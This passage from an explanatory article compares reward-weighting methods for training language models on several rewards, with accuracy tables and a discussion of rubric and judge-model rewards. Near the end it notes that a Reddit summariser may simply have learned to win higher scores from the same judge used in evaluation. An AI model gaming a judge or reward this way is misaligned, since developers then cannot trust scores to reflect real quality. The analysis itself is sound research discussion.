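| GDPO with a conditioned length reward | 2.07 | 0.11 | −1.82 |

GDPO discourages the correct but long answer most strongly, because few answers in this group break the length limit and so the length reward has a small standard deviation. Rescaling the robot's objectives had the same problem, since removing one policy from the set changed how many parcels a collision was worth. The last three methods prefer the long correct answer to the wrong ones.

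Whether that is an improvement depends on what the second reward is for. Suppose it is for protecting privacy, and the eighth correct answer reveals a customer's address. GDPO's strong penalty is then appropriate. With saturation-aware weights, this answer has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely, even though the model has already learned to protect privacy almost every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't force the model to keep what it has learned. The weight rises again if the average privacy score falls, but by then the model is revealing more addresses. A limit with a multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, suits this kind of reward better.

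### Comparing the weighting methods directly

Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to give short, correct answers to math problems. The table shows its average accuracy on four benchmarks over two or three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
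| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

The GRPO result isn't a fair comparison, because that run also had a format reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. GDPO's answers were much shorter than those of the last two methods, so part of its lower accuracy may come from a different trade-off between accuracy and length. SAW and saturation-aware weighting can be compared more directly, because their answers were equally long, but the 2.5-point difference between them is not much larger than the variation between runs. A separate evaluation on the kind of problem used in training provides firmer evidence. Saturation-aware weighting solved 53.3 per cent of those problems and SAW 51.0 per cent, with standard deviations below 1 point over three runs.

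Of the methods in the table, only saturation-aware weighting had a higher average than the untrained model. Its accuracy on AIME fell from 50.0 to 28.3 per cent, but gains on the other three benchmarks more than made up for the loss.

In a larger set of comparisons with GDPO, using one training run per setting, saturation-aware weighting gave higher accuracy in 12 of 15 cases. In programming, models trained with it passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, but their programs also had more errors on three of the four.

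A low average can also mean that a reward is faulty. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to 0 for a fixed 30 per cent of answers, however short they were. This lowers the average, so the program treats length as something the model still has to learn. Correctness fell by 2.1 percentage points with saturation-aware weighting, 2.3 with SAW and 5.9 with GDPO. In these single runs, correctness therefore fell less with the weighting methods than with fixed weights. But a reward the model can never earn would keep its full weight throughout training.

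### Rubrics and model judges

With a rubric, a developer can train on qualities that no program can check. For example, a judge model might assess whether a reply to a customer answers the question, whether it is polite, and whether it promises a refund the company won't pay. Each item can be a separate reward. If GDPO weights them equally, politeness counts as much as the false promise, and an item that only one reply fails can outweigh both.

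He and colleagues tested two rubric rewards on a model that summarises posts from the discussion website Reddit. A version of Google's Gemini gave each summary two scores from 0 to 10, one for quality and one for conciseness. The average total rose from 14.69 before training to 18.20 with GRPO, 18.80 with GDPO and 19.07 with GDPO and SAW. The same judge scored the summaries in training and in the evaluation, so these results show that the model learned to get higher scores from that judge. We can't tell from them whether people would prefer the summaries, or whether training had pushed the scores beyond the point where they reflect quality well.

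Zhu and colleagues' experiment on photographs is a more independent test, because they used a judge in training but measured accuracy against the true labels. Training with rewards for format, an exact match with the label and short reasoning gave accuracies of 78.5 per cent on aircraft and 87.5 per cent on pets. Adding a judge that scored each answer from 0 to 10 lowered these to 77.5 and 85.7 per cent. When they also added a reward for answers close in meaning to the label, accuracy rose to 79.3 and 88.6 per cent, the best results in that comparison. The judge's scores were therefore useful only in combination with the reward for close meaning, and a developer who tested the judge by itself would have left it out.
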